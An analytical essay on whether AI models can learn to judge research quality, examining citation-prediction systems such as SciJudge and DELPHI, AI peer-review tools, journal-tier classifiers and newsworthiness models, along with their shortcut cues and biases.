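A model can be more consistent than the people it learned from. Suppose seven in ten experts would prefer the first abstract in a pair. Two random experts will then agree on this pair only 58% of the time. A model trained on many similar pairs learns to give the first abstract a probability of about 0.7, so if it always picks the more probable answer, it will pick the first abstract every time. Random errors in the labels largely cancel out during training, and the model's judgment doesn't vary from day to day as a person's can. In management research, Gong and colleagues found kappas of 0.50 to 0.60 between pairs of fine-tuned models, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 within their human panels. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can disagree much less than human committees do, especially when the models come from the same family.

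But training cancels only the errors that judges don't share. A mild bias that most of them share, such as a liking for fashionable methods, becomes a fixed rule in the model. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly because both accept papers according to the number of references. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers agreed most about investigators for a similar reason, since counting someone's publications is easy and gives everyone the same answer. When funders make different errors, an unusual proposal rejected by one may still be accepted by another, but if every funder used the same model, they would all reject it.

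People can also reach agreement without becoming more accurate. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), Carnes and Pier measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so each panel had settled on its own answer. In 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR reviewers who revised their scores as real reviewers do but learned nothing new about the papers. The correlation between reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged among the best fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, which the simulation left out.

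Citations partly test whether the verdicts were right, and Cortes and Lawrence looked up those of the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, reviewers' answers to a separate question, whether a paper might have a major impact, correlated somewhat better with citations, at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated best, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence think clear writing may explain the link with confidence, by making reviewers more confident and papers easier to cite. The most cited rejected paper had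 more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

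## Can a model learn which papers will be highly cited?

The citations that Cortes and Lawrence looked up took seven years to accumulate. A funder has to choose before any of them exist, so it matters how much of a paper's citation record can be predicted on the day it appears. Citations are also convenient labels because they exist for millions of papers and combine the choices of far more people than any committee does.

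### Forecasting from early citations

Older forecasting methods ignored what a paper was about and extrapolated from its first few years. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built the best-known model of this kind from a century of physics papers. It combines three influences. Papers that already have many citations attract more because more people come across them. Every paper's novelty fades with time. Papers also differ in what the model calls fitness, written λ. After t years, the model expects a paper to have

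c(t) = 30 × (exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

citations. Here μ sets how soon the citations arrive, σ sets how long they keep coming, and 30 stands for the typical number of references in a paper. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. A paper's lifetime total is therefore 30 × (exp(λ) − 1), which is about 52 citations for a fitness of 1 and about 192 for a fitness of 2.

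To forecast a paper's citations, the researchers fitted λ, μ and σ to its early citations and extended the curve. With five years of data on physics papers from the 1960s, the predicted range contained the citation counts of 93.5% of the papers 25 years later.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) disputed the model's accuracy in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*. They repeated the analysis and got enormous errors for 14.75% of papers, including fitness values above 10, which would imply more than 660,000 lifetime citations. They found that a paper's short-term citations predicted its long-term citations better than the model did. The model's creators replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, meaning that the curve had followed random bumps in the early data. They said that standard corrections prevent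 this and that the corrected model beats the simpler method.

Whoever was right, the model does not have taste in the sense used here. It defines a paper's fitness by how the community responds and, by design, does not assess the paper's intrinsic value. It can therefore make a forecast only after the community has begun to respond.

### DELPHI and the charge of bias

*Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (Weis and Jacobson, 2021) used much more information about the early response. Its system, DELPHI, learned from a network of papers, authors and institutions drawn from 42 life-science journals. It tried to identify papers that would be in the top 5% for centrality five years after publication. A paper is central if other central papers cite it, which is also how PageRank scores web pages. DELPHI adjusts this measure for a paper's age.

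In a blinded test on 20 landmark biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, DELPHI identified 19. The result shows that it seldom misses a landmark, but not how many unimportant papers it would also have flagged.

Critics objected that DELPHI would reward people who were already successful. *Algorithms predict the success of publications*, in the Swiss magazine Horizons, quotes Andreas Bender as saying that it would "perpetuate existing academic biases into the future". Daniel Koch complained that a system built on citation metrics optimises "scientific self-reference". Julia Gala de Pablo said that she would never want such software to analyse her "clearly Hispanic-sounding female name" for funding decisions.

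Weis and Jacobson replied, on MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* page, that they built DELPHI to find good work that existing metrics overlook, and that experts should use it alongside their own judgment. MIT News, in *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*, reports that DELPHI found 60% of the high-impact papers that a simple citation threshold would miss.

That answers part of the charge, since a threshold on early citations is probably at least as biased. But according to a footnote in the reply, before a paper has any citations, "only reputational features (e.g. author, network, journal) exist". DELPHI did not use the text, so on publication day it could score a paper only by its origins. The 42 journals also include many of the most prestigious in the life sciences and leave out most of the places where a neglected paper might appear. When Weis and Jacobson listed papers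 from 2018 that they expected to have high impact, nearly half came from *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*.

### Predicting from the text

Language models can use a paper's content, which is available before anyone has reacted to it. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) converted the title and abstract of each paper on arXiv, a large preprint server, into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a small network to predict citations from those numbers and the publication date. For papers from 2021, the predicted and actual rankings by five-year citations had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.47 for PageRank, which also depends on how much attention the citing papers go on to receive. Li and Jacobson attribute the gap to this dependence, because that attention is hard to foresee from an abstract.

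The 0.62 probably overstates how well the model judges individual papers, because Li and Jacobson did not adjust citations for field. The model can gain accuracy just by recognising that a paper belongs to a highly cited field.

In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) combined text with information about authors, venues and references for two million papers to predict citations over the first five years. The predictions are typically off by a factor of about two. When they changed one detail at a time for 20 computer science papers, changing the venue had the largest effect on the predictions, and changing the authors had much less. The sample is tiny, but this suggests that models given a paper's venue rely on it heavily. Replacing the text also changed the predictions substantially, so the model did use the content.

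### Training a judge on 720,341 pairs

Tong and colleagues designed their training to remove these shortcuts. They started with 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics. They gave the judge model, SciJudge, only the papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, and prompted it to pick the paper with more citations rather than the better paper.

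For each pair, the model writes eight answers. Training then compares each answer's reward r, which is 1 or 0, with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers much more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. If six are right, each right answer gets only about +0.6. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model gets right only some of the time. The reward depends only on the final pick, so training doesn't directly correct bad reasoning that leads to a right answer.

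In one example, SciJudge compared a paper on an algorithm for training language models with a paper on generating training data. It correctly picked the algorithm paper. Its stated reason was that optimisation methods last longer than data pipelines, which change often. This is a sensible argument about what other researchers will use, and it can be made without assessing whether either method works.

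The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 82.7% |
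| GPT-5.4, no special training | 81.6% | – |

Larger models did better after training. Accuracy also rose with the amount of training data, by about the same number of points for each doubling.

The best judge beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse in physics and mathematics. So training on citations brought a small open model to about the level of a much stronger general one. GPT-5.4 may already have learned much of what can be learned from citations, or it may have memorized how highly cited some of these papers became.

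The test also leaves out close pairs. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least 32 citations and have at least twice as many as the other, so a pair with 100 and 60 citations would be excluded. A funder choosing among the best applications mostly faces close comparisons like that one.

### How much of the gain is judgment?

Tong and colleagues count a pick as correct only if the model chooses the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, so it must have picked by position on most pairs rather than guessing at random.

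Training can therefore raise the score in two ways. The model can get better at telling which paper will have more citations, or its answers can stop depending on the order in which the papers are presented. Suppose an untrained model is right in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and changes its answer with the order on 20. If each order counted separately, it would be right 80% of the time, because it gets half of the inconsistent answers right. After training, it is right in both orders on 83 pairs, wrong in both on 13, and inconsistent on 4. Its score under the strict rule has risen from 70% to 83%, but its accuracy with each order counted separately has risen only from 80% to 85%.

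Tong and colleagues do not report how often the models were inconsistent, but a model's ordinary accuracy must lie between its score under the strict rule and the midpoint between that score and 100%. The smallest model's ordinary accuracy was therefore at most 53% before training and at least 62% afterwards, so at least 9 points of its 57-point gain reflect better judgment. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the range is 70% to 85% before training and 83% to 91% afterwards. Because these ranges overlap, its 13-point gain could in principle come entirely from reduced position bias. That is unlikely, since it would require the untrained model to have almost never been wrong in both orders, but the improvement in judgment could still be much smaller than 13 points.

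### Tests on other years, fields and measures

Tong and colleagues tested whether the judgment transfers to other cases. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
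| Online attention, measured by Altmetric | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints from bioRxiv | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The papers from late 2025 appeared after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from, so that model cannot have already learned how often they were cited. The judge's results on these papers are the best evidence that it can make real forecasts. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when the papers were only about 7 to 11 months old. The counts measure early popularity, while Tong and colleagues define impact as citations over all future years.

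SciJudge's high score on ICLR reviews is due in large part to how the pairs were chosen. Tong and colleagues dropped papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then matched papers from the top 10% with papers from the bottom 10%. The ratings of the two papers typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so two committees would rarely disagree about which was better. The test shows that SciJudge can tell admired papers from very weak ones, but not that it can judge the borderline papers on which committees disagree.

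Altmetric scores count mentions in places such as news reports and social media. A judge that predicts these scores well has learned more than researchers' citation habits. However, a judge that had learned only to spot fashionable topics would probably predict them well too.

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on computer science alone. The 30-billion-parameter model's score in physics still rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, but training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored almost the same in physics after training on computer science alone (79.1%) as after training on all fields (79.4%), which included nearly 600,000 physics pairs. It may have learned something general about what scientists cite, but it may also have learned to ignore the order of the papers in each pair, which would help equally in every field because every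 test uses the same scoring rule.

Biology was harder for the judge, which gained 5.6 points on bioRxiv, a preprint server absent from the training data, even though the more-cited paper in each pair had at least four times as many citations as the other. With only 160 pairs, this gain could easily be a few points too high or too low.

Two further tests controlled for reputation and topic. The first used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in each pair linked to the same computer scientist and drawn from the same subfield and the same quarter of a year. The second used 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training improved both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests. The judge is not given authors' names, but an abstract can contain clues that the work came from a famous laboratory, and the first test makes such clues much less useful. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the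 controls cannot remove every bias, that their field categories are coarse, and that a title and abstract leave out much of what an expert would want to read. They also ran all the tests themselves, so an independent retest of SciJudge would be especially valuable.

### What a citation count measures

Citations mostly measure how much other researchers use a paper. The most cited paper on Weis and Jacobson's list for 2018 describes a way to combine single-cell data from different experiments. By 2019 it had 1,040 citations, more than twice as many as any other paper on the list. Many laboratories needed the tool and cited it, so the paper was important in the sense that much later work depended on it. But an important result may get few citations because it settles a question and leaves no reason for a follow-up, or because few people study the problem.

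Studies differ on how closely expert opinion tracks citations. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.568 between human review scores and citations for 126 papers. The best method using a language model, which rated papers in groups, reached 0.380. But the study also cites earlier work in which the correlation for human scores was only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones. When a sample mixes accepted and rejected papers, acceptance may account for part of the correlation, because publication at a major conference brings readers. Among 8,586 accepted ICLR papers, review scores had no relation to a measure of how far a paper disrupted earlier work.

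A paper's citations also depend on its earlier citations. Researchers can see what others have cited when they decide what to read and cite, so a small early lead may grow. This effect is hard to measure because each paper has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by creating several histories of the same market.

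Researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people on a website. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts.

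Social influence made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. It also made success harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, and success became more unequal and even harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to predict hits partly because there is a limit to what anyone could predict, however much they know.

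If citations work in a similar way, some of the labels SciJudge was trained on reflect luck, and no amount of training data would help it predict those. The result for very good and very bad songs also fits the high scores on pairs with wide gaps, where quality is most likely to show. Unlike music listeners, though, researchers have professional reasons to look past popularity, since a method that doesn't work will waste months of their time. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues thought that social influence was weaker in their experiment than in real cultural markets, and scientists are also exposed to prestige and publicity.

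Luck limits how accurately a model can predict citations, but the model can improve its accuracy by predicting which topics will become popular. Training on citations rewards this, so the model can match more labels than a perfect judge of quality would. A score of 82.7% therefore can't show how much of SciJudge's skill is recognising good work and how much is predicting popularity.

### Papers that the field recognises late

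Citations can also arrive too late to serve as labels. Wang, Song and Barabási note that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers, but not for those with the most citations in the long run. They suggest that the further a discovery departs from current thinking, the longer its field takes to appreciate it. Their model cannot handle the extreme cases. Citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's mathematical work on random networks rose sharply four decades after publication, when other scientists began to study real networks. Citations to older papers on superconductivity also rose after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s.

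Erdős and Rényi's work would probably have been labelled the loser in many pairs in a training set assembled ten years after it appeared. Whether this counts as an error depends on why recognition came late. If the field was slow to understand a good idea, a judge with taste could have done better than the label. If the idea became important only because of later events, perhaps nobody could have predicted it, and a judge that rated the work low made a reasonable forecast.

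Citations counted soon after publication can also mislead. Between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, the impact factor of the journal *Cell*, which counts citations to papers from the previous two years, fell. Wang, Song and Barabási estimate that the lifetime citations of its papers rose over the same period but arrived later. A judge trained on two-year counts would have learned to rate *Cell* lower as its papers became more influential. SciJudge has a similar weakness, because some of its training papers were only about a year old when Tong and colleagues collected the counts. Li and Jacobson found that citations over five years were easier to predict than citations over one year, because the longer record is less noisy. Waiting therefore improves the labels, but the judge then learns from older papers.

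### When predictions affect the outcome

All of these tests assume that the prediction doesn't influence the citations. That assumption would fail if funders or readers began to use the scores. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the music experiment, reversed the popularity rankings so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

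A published citation forecast could have the same effect as a false download count. Readers would turn first to the papers with high scores, and some of those papers would receive citations they would not otherwise have received. The forecast would then look more accurate than it was, and the next model would be trained on those citations. Bender's objection to DELPHI is strongest here, because any bias in the model would enter the citation record. Tong and colleagues have already used SciJudge to train a model that proposes research ideas, so SciJudge's judgments can also affect which papers people write.

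## Can a model learn what reviewers and editors select?

Reviewers and editors judge a paper before it has any citations, so early luck with readers can't affect their verdicts. A model trained to judge submissions would have to make the same kind of decision. But the verdicts are noisy labels, since a second committee would replace about half of the papers that a conference accepts.

### Predicting review scores

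In 2018 Kang and colleagues released PeerRead, a public collection of computer science papers with their reviews and the conferences' accept-or-reject decisions. Early models used a paper's text to predict whether the conference had accepted it and what scores the reviewers had given. Newer systems are language models that write a whole review, including a score.

One of them is CycleReviewer, which *CycleResearcher* (2024) introduced. The spread of its scores closely resembles that of human reviewers' scores. For both, a paper's lowest score tends to be around 3, 5 or 6. This similarity shows only that CycleReviewer uses the scale as people do, although *CycleResearcher* treats it as strong evidence of meaningful assessment. Randomly shuffling the human scores among the papers would leave their spread unchanged but make the scores useless.

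A more informative test is whether a model ranks papers in the same order as people do. *DeepReview* (2025) tested this for DeepReviewer, a model with 14 billion parameters. According to *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, CycleReviewer reads only the paper, while DeepReviewer also retrieves literature that was available before the paper was submitted. The rank correlation between DeepReviewer's scores and human ratings was 0.36 for ICLR 2024 and 0.40 for ICLR 2025.

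These figures look better than the agreement between two people. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that the correlation r between two reviews of the same ICLR paper was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the year. But a paper's overall rating usually averages several reviews, and an average is easier to match than a single review. The correlation between one additional reviewer and the average of k others is

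r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With four reviews per paper, this gives 0.30 to 0.40, so DeepReviewer seems to match human ratings about as well as one more human reviewer would. A perfect judge, whose scores equalled the average of a very large panel, would reach 0.70 to 0.77. The comparison is rough because reviewers often revise their scores after discussion, and revised scores agree more closely than the scores used for these estimates.

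DeepReviewer also correctly predicted 64% of ICLR 2024's decisions to accept or reject papers, but predicting rejection for every paper would be about as accurate at a conference that accepted a third of its submissions.

Training improved the accuracy of the scores more than the ranking of the papers. DeepReviewer's average squared error was 66% lower than that of models that were only prompted, and 45% lower than that of the largest CycleReviewer. Its rank correlation was only 25% higher than that of one prompted system and 6% higher than CycleReviewer's. Suppose a model ranks papers perfectly but scores each one two points too high. Its squared error is 4, and learning to subtract two points would remove that error without changing the ranking. Much of these systems' gain from training may come from corrections like this.

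*Beyond Rating* (2026) also found that trained AI reviewers made smaller score errors than untrained Llama models. It argues that predicting ratings is a poor test of an AI reviewer, and that a better test is whether it finds the weaknesses human reviewers find.

### Trials at conferences

Conferences have begun to use AI reviews, mainly to criticise papers rather than choose among them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave every main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on technical accuracy and on suggestions for the research. ICLR 2025 used AI to give human reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) recommends starting with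 this use because it leaves the reviewers and chairs in place.

These trials are good evidence that AI can produce useful criticism. Judging importance is a separate skill, because a reviewer can find every gap in a proof without knowing whether the theorem was worth proving. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have often taken markers of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they did not suit, and thinks AI evaluation tools are especially prone to this. A conference that trusts a system to find errors may also let it rank papers by importance, even though nobody has tested it for that.

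### Learning from journal tiers

Gong and colleagues' models learn from editors' decisions to publish, and predict a journal's tier from a short research pitch. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, and Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three inexpensive models in each field. Fine-tuning all of them took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a data-center GPU. The test sets contained 120 pitches in management and 200 in each other field, divided equally among the tiers, so guessing would score 25%.

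| Field | Training pitches | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 trained on management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% | 43.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% | 43.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
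| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 33.0% |

Fine-tuning helped all three models in all eight fields, by 35 points on average. With 200 pitches, a score near 55% could easily be seven points too high or too low, but the gains are far larger. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between fields. Psychology had about half as many training pitches as business and finance, yet its best model scored 30 points higher.

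In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches. Individually, they chose the right tier 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote was not tied. The majority vote of a panel of 174 junior researchers was right 40.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model, the small Qwen3-4B, was right 59.2% of the time, while the leading models without fine-tuning averaged 31.1%.

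The editors were at a disadvantage. They normally judge whole papers, but here they saw one paragraph at a time and typically spent about two minutes on it. The models had learned from thousands of pitches with known tiers, whereas the editors had only a description of each tier. The editors agreed moderately about which pitches were better (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all about exact tiers, so they lost some accuracy by drawing the boundaries in different places. Asking them to compare pairs would have avoided this problem, but only the models were tested that way.

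The editors and the models were also often right about different pitches. On the 89 pitches without a tie, the averaged predictions of two fine-tuned models were right 56 times and the editors 37 times. Both were right on 24 pitches, close to the 23 expected if their successes were unrelated (56 × 37 / 89). Two judges of the same ideas would normally overlap more than that, because both would tend to get the clearest cases right. The sample is small, and the editors favoured the middle tiers while the models were better at the extremes, which would reduce the overlap. Still, the result suggests that the models were not simply better at what the editors were doing.

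Gong and colleagues point out that this makes the two sources complementary, since at least one of them was right on 77.5% of the pitches. To benefit, an editor would need to know which source to trust on each pitch.

### Confidence and written reasoning

A fine-tuned model also gives a probability for its answer. In every combination of model and field, this probability was higher on average when the answer was right. The gap ranged from about 7 points in management to 24 in psychology. On the 10% of pitches where each model assigned its answers the highest probabilities, accuracy averaged 94.6% across all models and fields.

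The probabilities also matched actual accuracy fairly well. For GPT-4.1-nano, confidence and accuracy typically differed by about 9 points, compared with 63 points for GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning. An editor could therefore use the model to sort the pitches where its confidence is high, and read the rest. This would save less work in management, where accuracy fell to between 73% and 80% on the most confident quarter of pitches.

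Gong and colleagues see this as a sign of real evaluative judgment, because a skilled reviewer knows when they are guessing. But a model that relies on subject matter would show the same pattern. It would be confident, and usually right, about a pitch on a subject that only one tier publishes, and unsure about one on a subject that every tier publishes.

For management, they also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing before answering. An answer earned a reward of 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, but only if the written reasoning pointed to the same tier as the final answer. These models reached 40.3%, well below all the models trained to give the tier directly. Reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 either, which scored 31.2% across all eight fields with extended reasoning and 32.3% without it.

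Gong and colleagues explain this result much as Polanyi would, by saying that examples can convey standards that people cannot put into words. That may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. First, the reasoning models were trained with rewards, which indicate only how good a model's own answer was, while fine-tuning shows a model the correct answer. The reasoning models may therefore have learned less from the same pitches. Second, writing out its reasoning may make it harder for a model to use a cue that nobody would offer as a reason, such as "papers on this subject usually appear in minor journals". Whatever the explanation, the result may be specific to this training method, since Tong and colleagues' citation judge learned well while writing out its reasoning.

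### Do near-chance scores rule out surface cues?

Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't explain their results, because models without fine-tuning scored close to chance on the same pitches and would have done better if the cues were enough.

The near-chance scores rule out only the cues that an untrained model already connects with the tiers. A model may detect a cue without associating it with a tier. Suppose every pitch about gardening came from a journal in the lowest tier. An untrained model would recognise the subject, but nothing would link gardening to the answer "limited", which the prompt defines as a weak contribution. After fine-tuning, the model could classify every gardening pitch correctly without assessing the ideas.

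The untrained models were also more capable than their scores suggest, since they succeeded at comparing pairs of pitches. In another test, Gong and colleagues described the tiers by naming lists of journals. The models often wrote out the journals on those lists, then matched the pitch to a group of them by style and topic. Gong and colleagues excluded this prompt from their main comparison because it let the models identify the venue instead of judging the idea. But the clues to the venue were in the pitches, so fine-tuned models could have learned to use them too. However, the untrained models still scored below the fine-tuned ones with this prompt, so the information they already had about journals was not enough to close the gap.

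A pitch's subject could reveal a lot about its journal's tier. In psychology, the "fair" tier includes journals on ageing, happiness and the psychology of women, and the "limited" tier includes journals on religion, infancy and ecology. The top tier includes journals that mainly publish reviews, so pitching a review article also hints at the tier. Gong and colleagues flagged the review journals for separate checks. They attribute the high score in psychology to its standardised way of presenting research, but the specialised journals could explain it equally well.

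Economics gives more direct evidence. The best model was right 97% of the time when it rated a pitch "fair" and 91% of the time when it rated one "limited". Many of the journals in those two tiers have a narrow subject, such as health economics, economic history, agriculture or post-Soviet affairs. The top tier consists of five general journals, and the model identified only 46% of their pitches. Fewer than half of the pitches it rated "strong" were in that tier. A model that relied on subject matter would produce this pattern. Larger differences in quality between the lower tiers could also produce it, but they would have to be very large to explain the 97%.

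Several of the tests limit which cues a model could use. A language model wrote all the pitches at about the same length, which removes most of the authors' own style, but it was instructed to keep their terminology and level of theoretical sophistication. Gong and colleagues say they removed the methods, but both of their sample pitches still name the study design, one of them a "three-wave dyadic survey". A model could therefore learn which designs go with which tier.

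They also cut the pitches from 120–150 words to 40–60, which removed most of the framing. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, a difference of 7 pitches out of 120. GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had scored slightly higher on the full pitches, so its dependence on details of presentation was not visible in the standard test. GPT-4.1 must have used something that remains in two or three sentences, but that could be the pitch's subject.

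A model trained on articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the pitches from 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The version trained on older articles used the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. Part of the drop may be due to the older training set being about a quarter smaller. The result shows that the model did not depend entirely on current fashions, but it may still have relied on subject matter, since journals keep their subjects for decades.

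Transfer between fields was weak. GPT-4.1 trained on management averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, compared with 65.3% for models trained on the field they were tested on. The three smaller models trained on management averaged 32% to 33%, about the same as leading models with no fine-tuning. So most of what they learned applied only to management. This could be because they learned subject cues, or because they learned real standards that differ between fields.

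The most direct check would compare pitches on the same subject from journals in different tiers, but none of these tests does that. The nearest substitute is *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied acceptances at ICLR. All the papers were submitted to the same conference, so differences between journals could not help predict acceptance. The study also corrected for dozens of variables that might reveal whether a paper was accepted, including topic and year.

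Researchers compared a model trained on texts and their verdicts with one that saw only each text's scores on written criteria and automatic checks. They measured how often each model ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The scores-only model's margin above chance was 61% of the trained model's. For example, if the trained model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, the scores-only model would rank about 62% correctly. When the two models chose different papers from a group, the trained model chose the accepted paper about twice as often as the scores-only model did.

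This is better evidence that training on verdicts teaches a model something beyond topic and stated criteria, though perhaps not which ideas matter. Spangher and colleagues had two people examine texts from several fields that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria. They noted clear writing most often, ahead of surprise and novelty. Reviewers have good reason to reward clear writing, but it doesn't make a paper important.

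### What editors wrongly reject

A model that learned exactly what editors value would also learn their mistakes. In 2015 Siler, Lee and Bero followed papers that three elite medical journals had accepted or rejected, and counted their later citations. According to a 2016 summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), the study found that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions but rejected many papers that became highly cited. The results suggest that a policy that raises the average quality of a journal's papers may also make the journal more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work.

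*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also found that rejections are informative on average. Papers that one journal had rejected received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Since the papers being compared appeared in the same journal, its prestige can't explain the difference. The first journal's editors or reviewers seem to have noticed a weakness that the second journal's missed or accepted.

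These findings are compatible, because an editor can be right about most papers and still miss some of the best. When an elite journal mistakenly rejects an unconventional paper and a specialised one publishes it, a model trained on journal tiers is taught that the idea is "fair" or "limited". If this happens often to one kind of work, the model learns to rate it low. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms.

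### Predicting what news editors choose

News editors decide what matters many times a day, and the layout of the page records their decisions. *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (2021) trained models to predict the page on which a newspaper had printed each article. For *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) collected 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages. They trained a separate small model for each of 31 outlets to predict which of two neighbouring articles the outlet displayed more prominently, by size or position.

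The models learned some outlets' choices well and others hardly at all. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 82% across the 13 outlets with listed results, but some of these figures are worse than they look. The model for the technology site Ars Technica was right 65% of the time. Its reported precision and recall imply that about 91% of the pairs had the same answer, so always giving that answer would have been much more accurate. The model for The Daily Climate was right 82% of the time, compared with about 53% for always giving the more common answer.

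Even the good scores may partly reflect the length of the text. The models read each article's text as it appeared on the homepage, and Welsh and colleagues note that prominent articles get longer headlines and summaries, so a model could often identify the larger article by its longer text. That might explain why their best model for *The New York Times* did much better at predicting size alone than at predicting size and position together.

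Welsh and colleagues also used the models to rank articles from other outlets. The models for Breitbart, on the right, and Mother Jones, on the left, produced some of the most similar rankings. The two newsrooms may share a sense of what is news, but the Breitbart model was one of the least reliable, and two models that rely on the same cue would also produce similar rankings. They say that they can't settle such questions without knowing how the outlets' own editors would rank the articles.

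*Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023) compared a model with two expert journalists at identifying which San Francisco policies had made the news, in a sample where one in three had. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 58.9, and the journalists scored about the same. Neither did very well, since labelling every policy newsworthy would score 50. The model had learned from past coverage of the city, while the journalists were not based there. They still found the model useful, and preferred its lists of policies to random ones 84% of the time.

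News editors' choices seem easier to put into words than scientific reviewers' choices. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured at least 85% of what a trained model could predict in journalism, compared with 61% for acceptance at ICLR. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only criteria, news values such as timeliness, impact and controversy. At best, the models' ratings came within one step of the experts' 92% of the time. The models had trouble with finer distinctions that required a reporter's knowledge of the subject.

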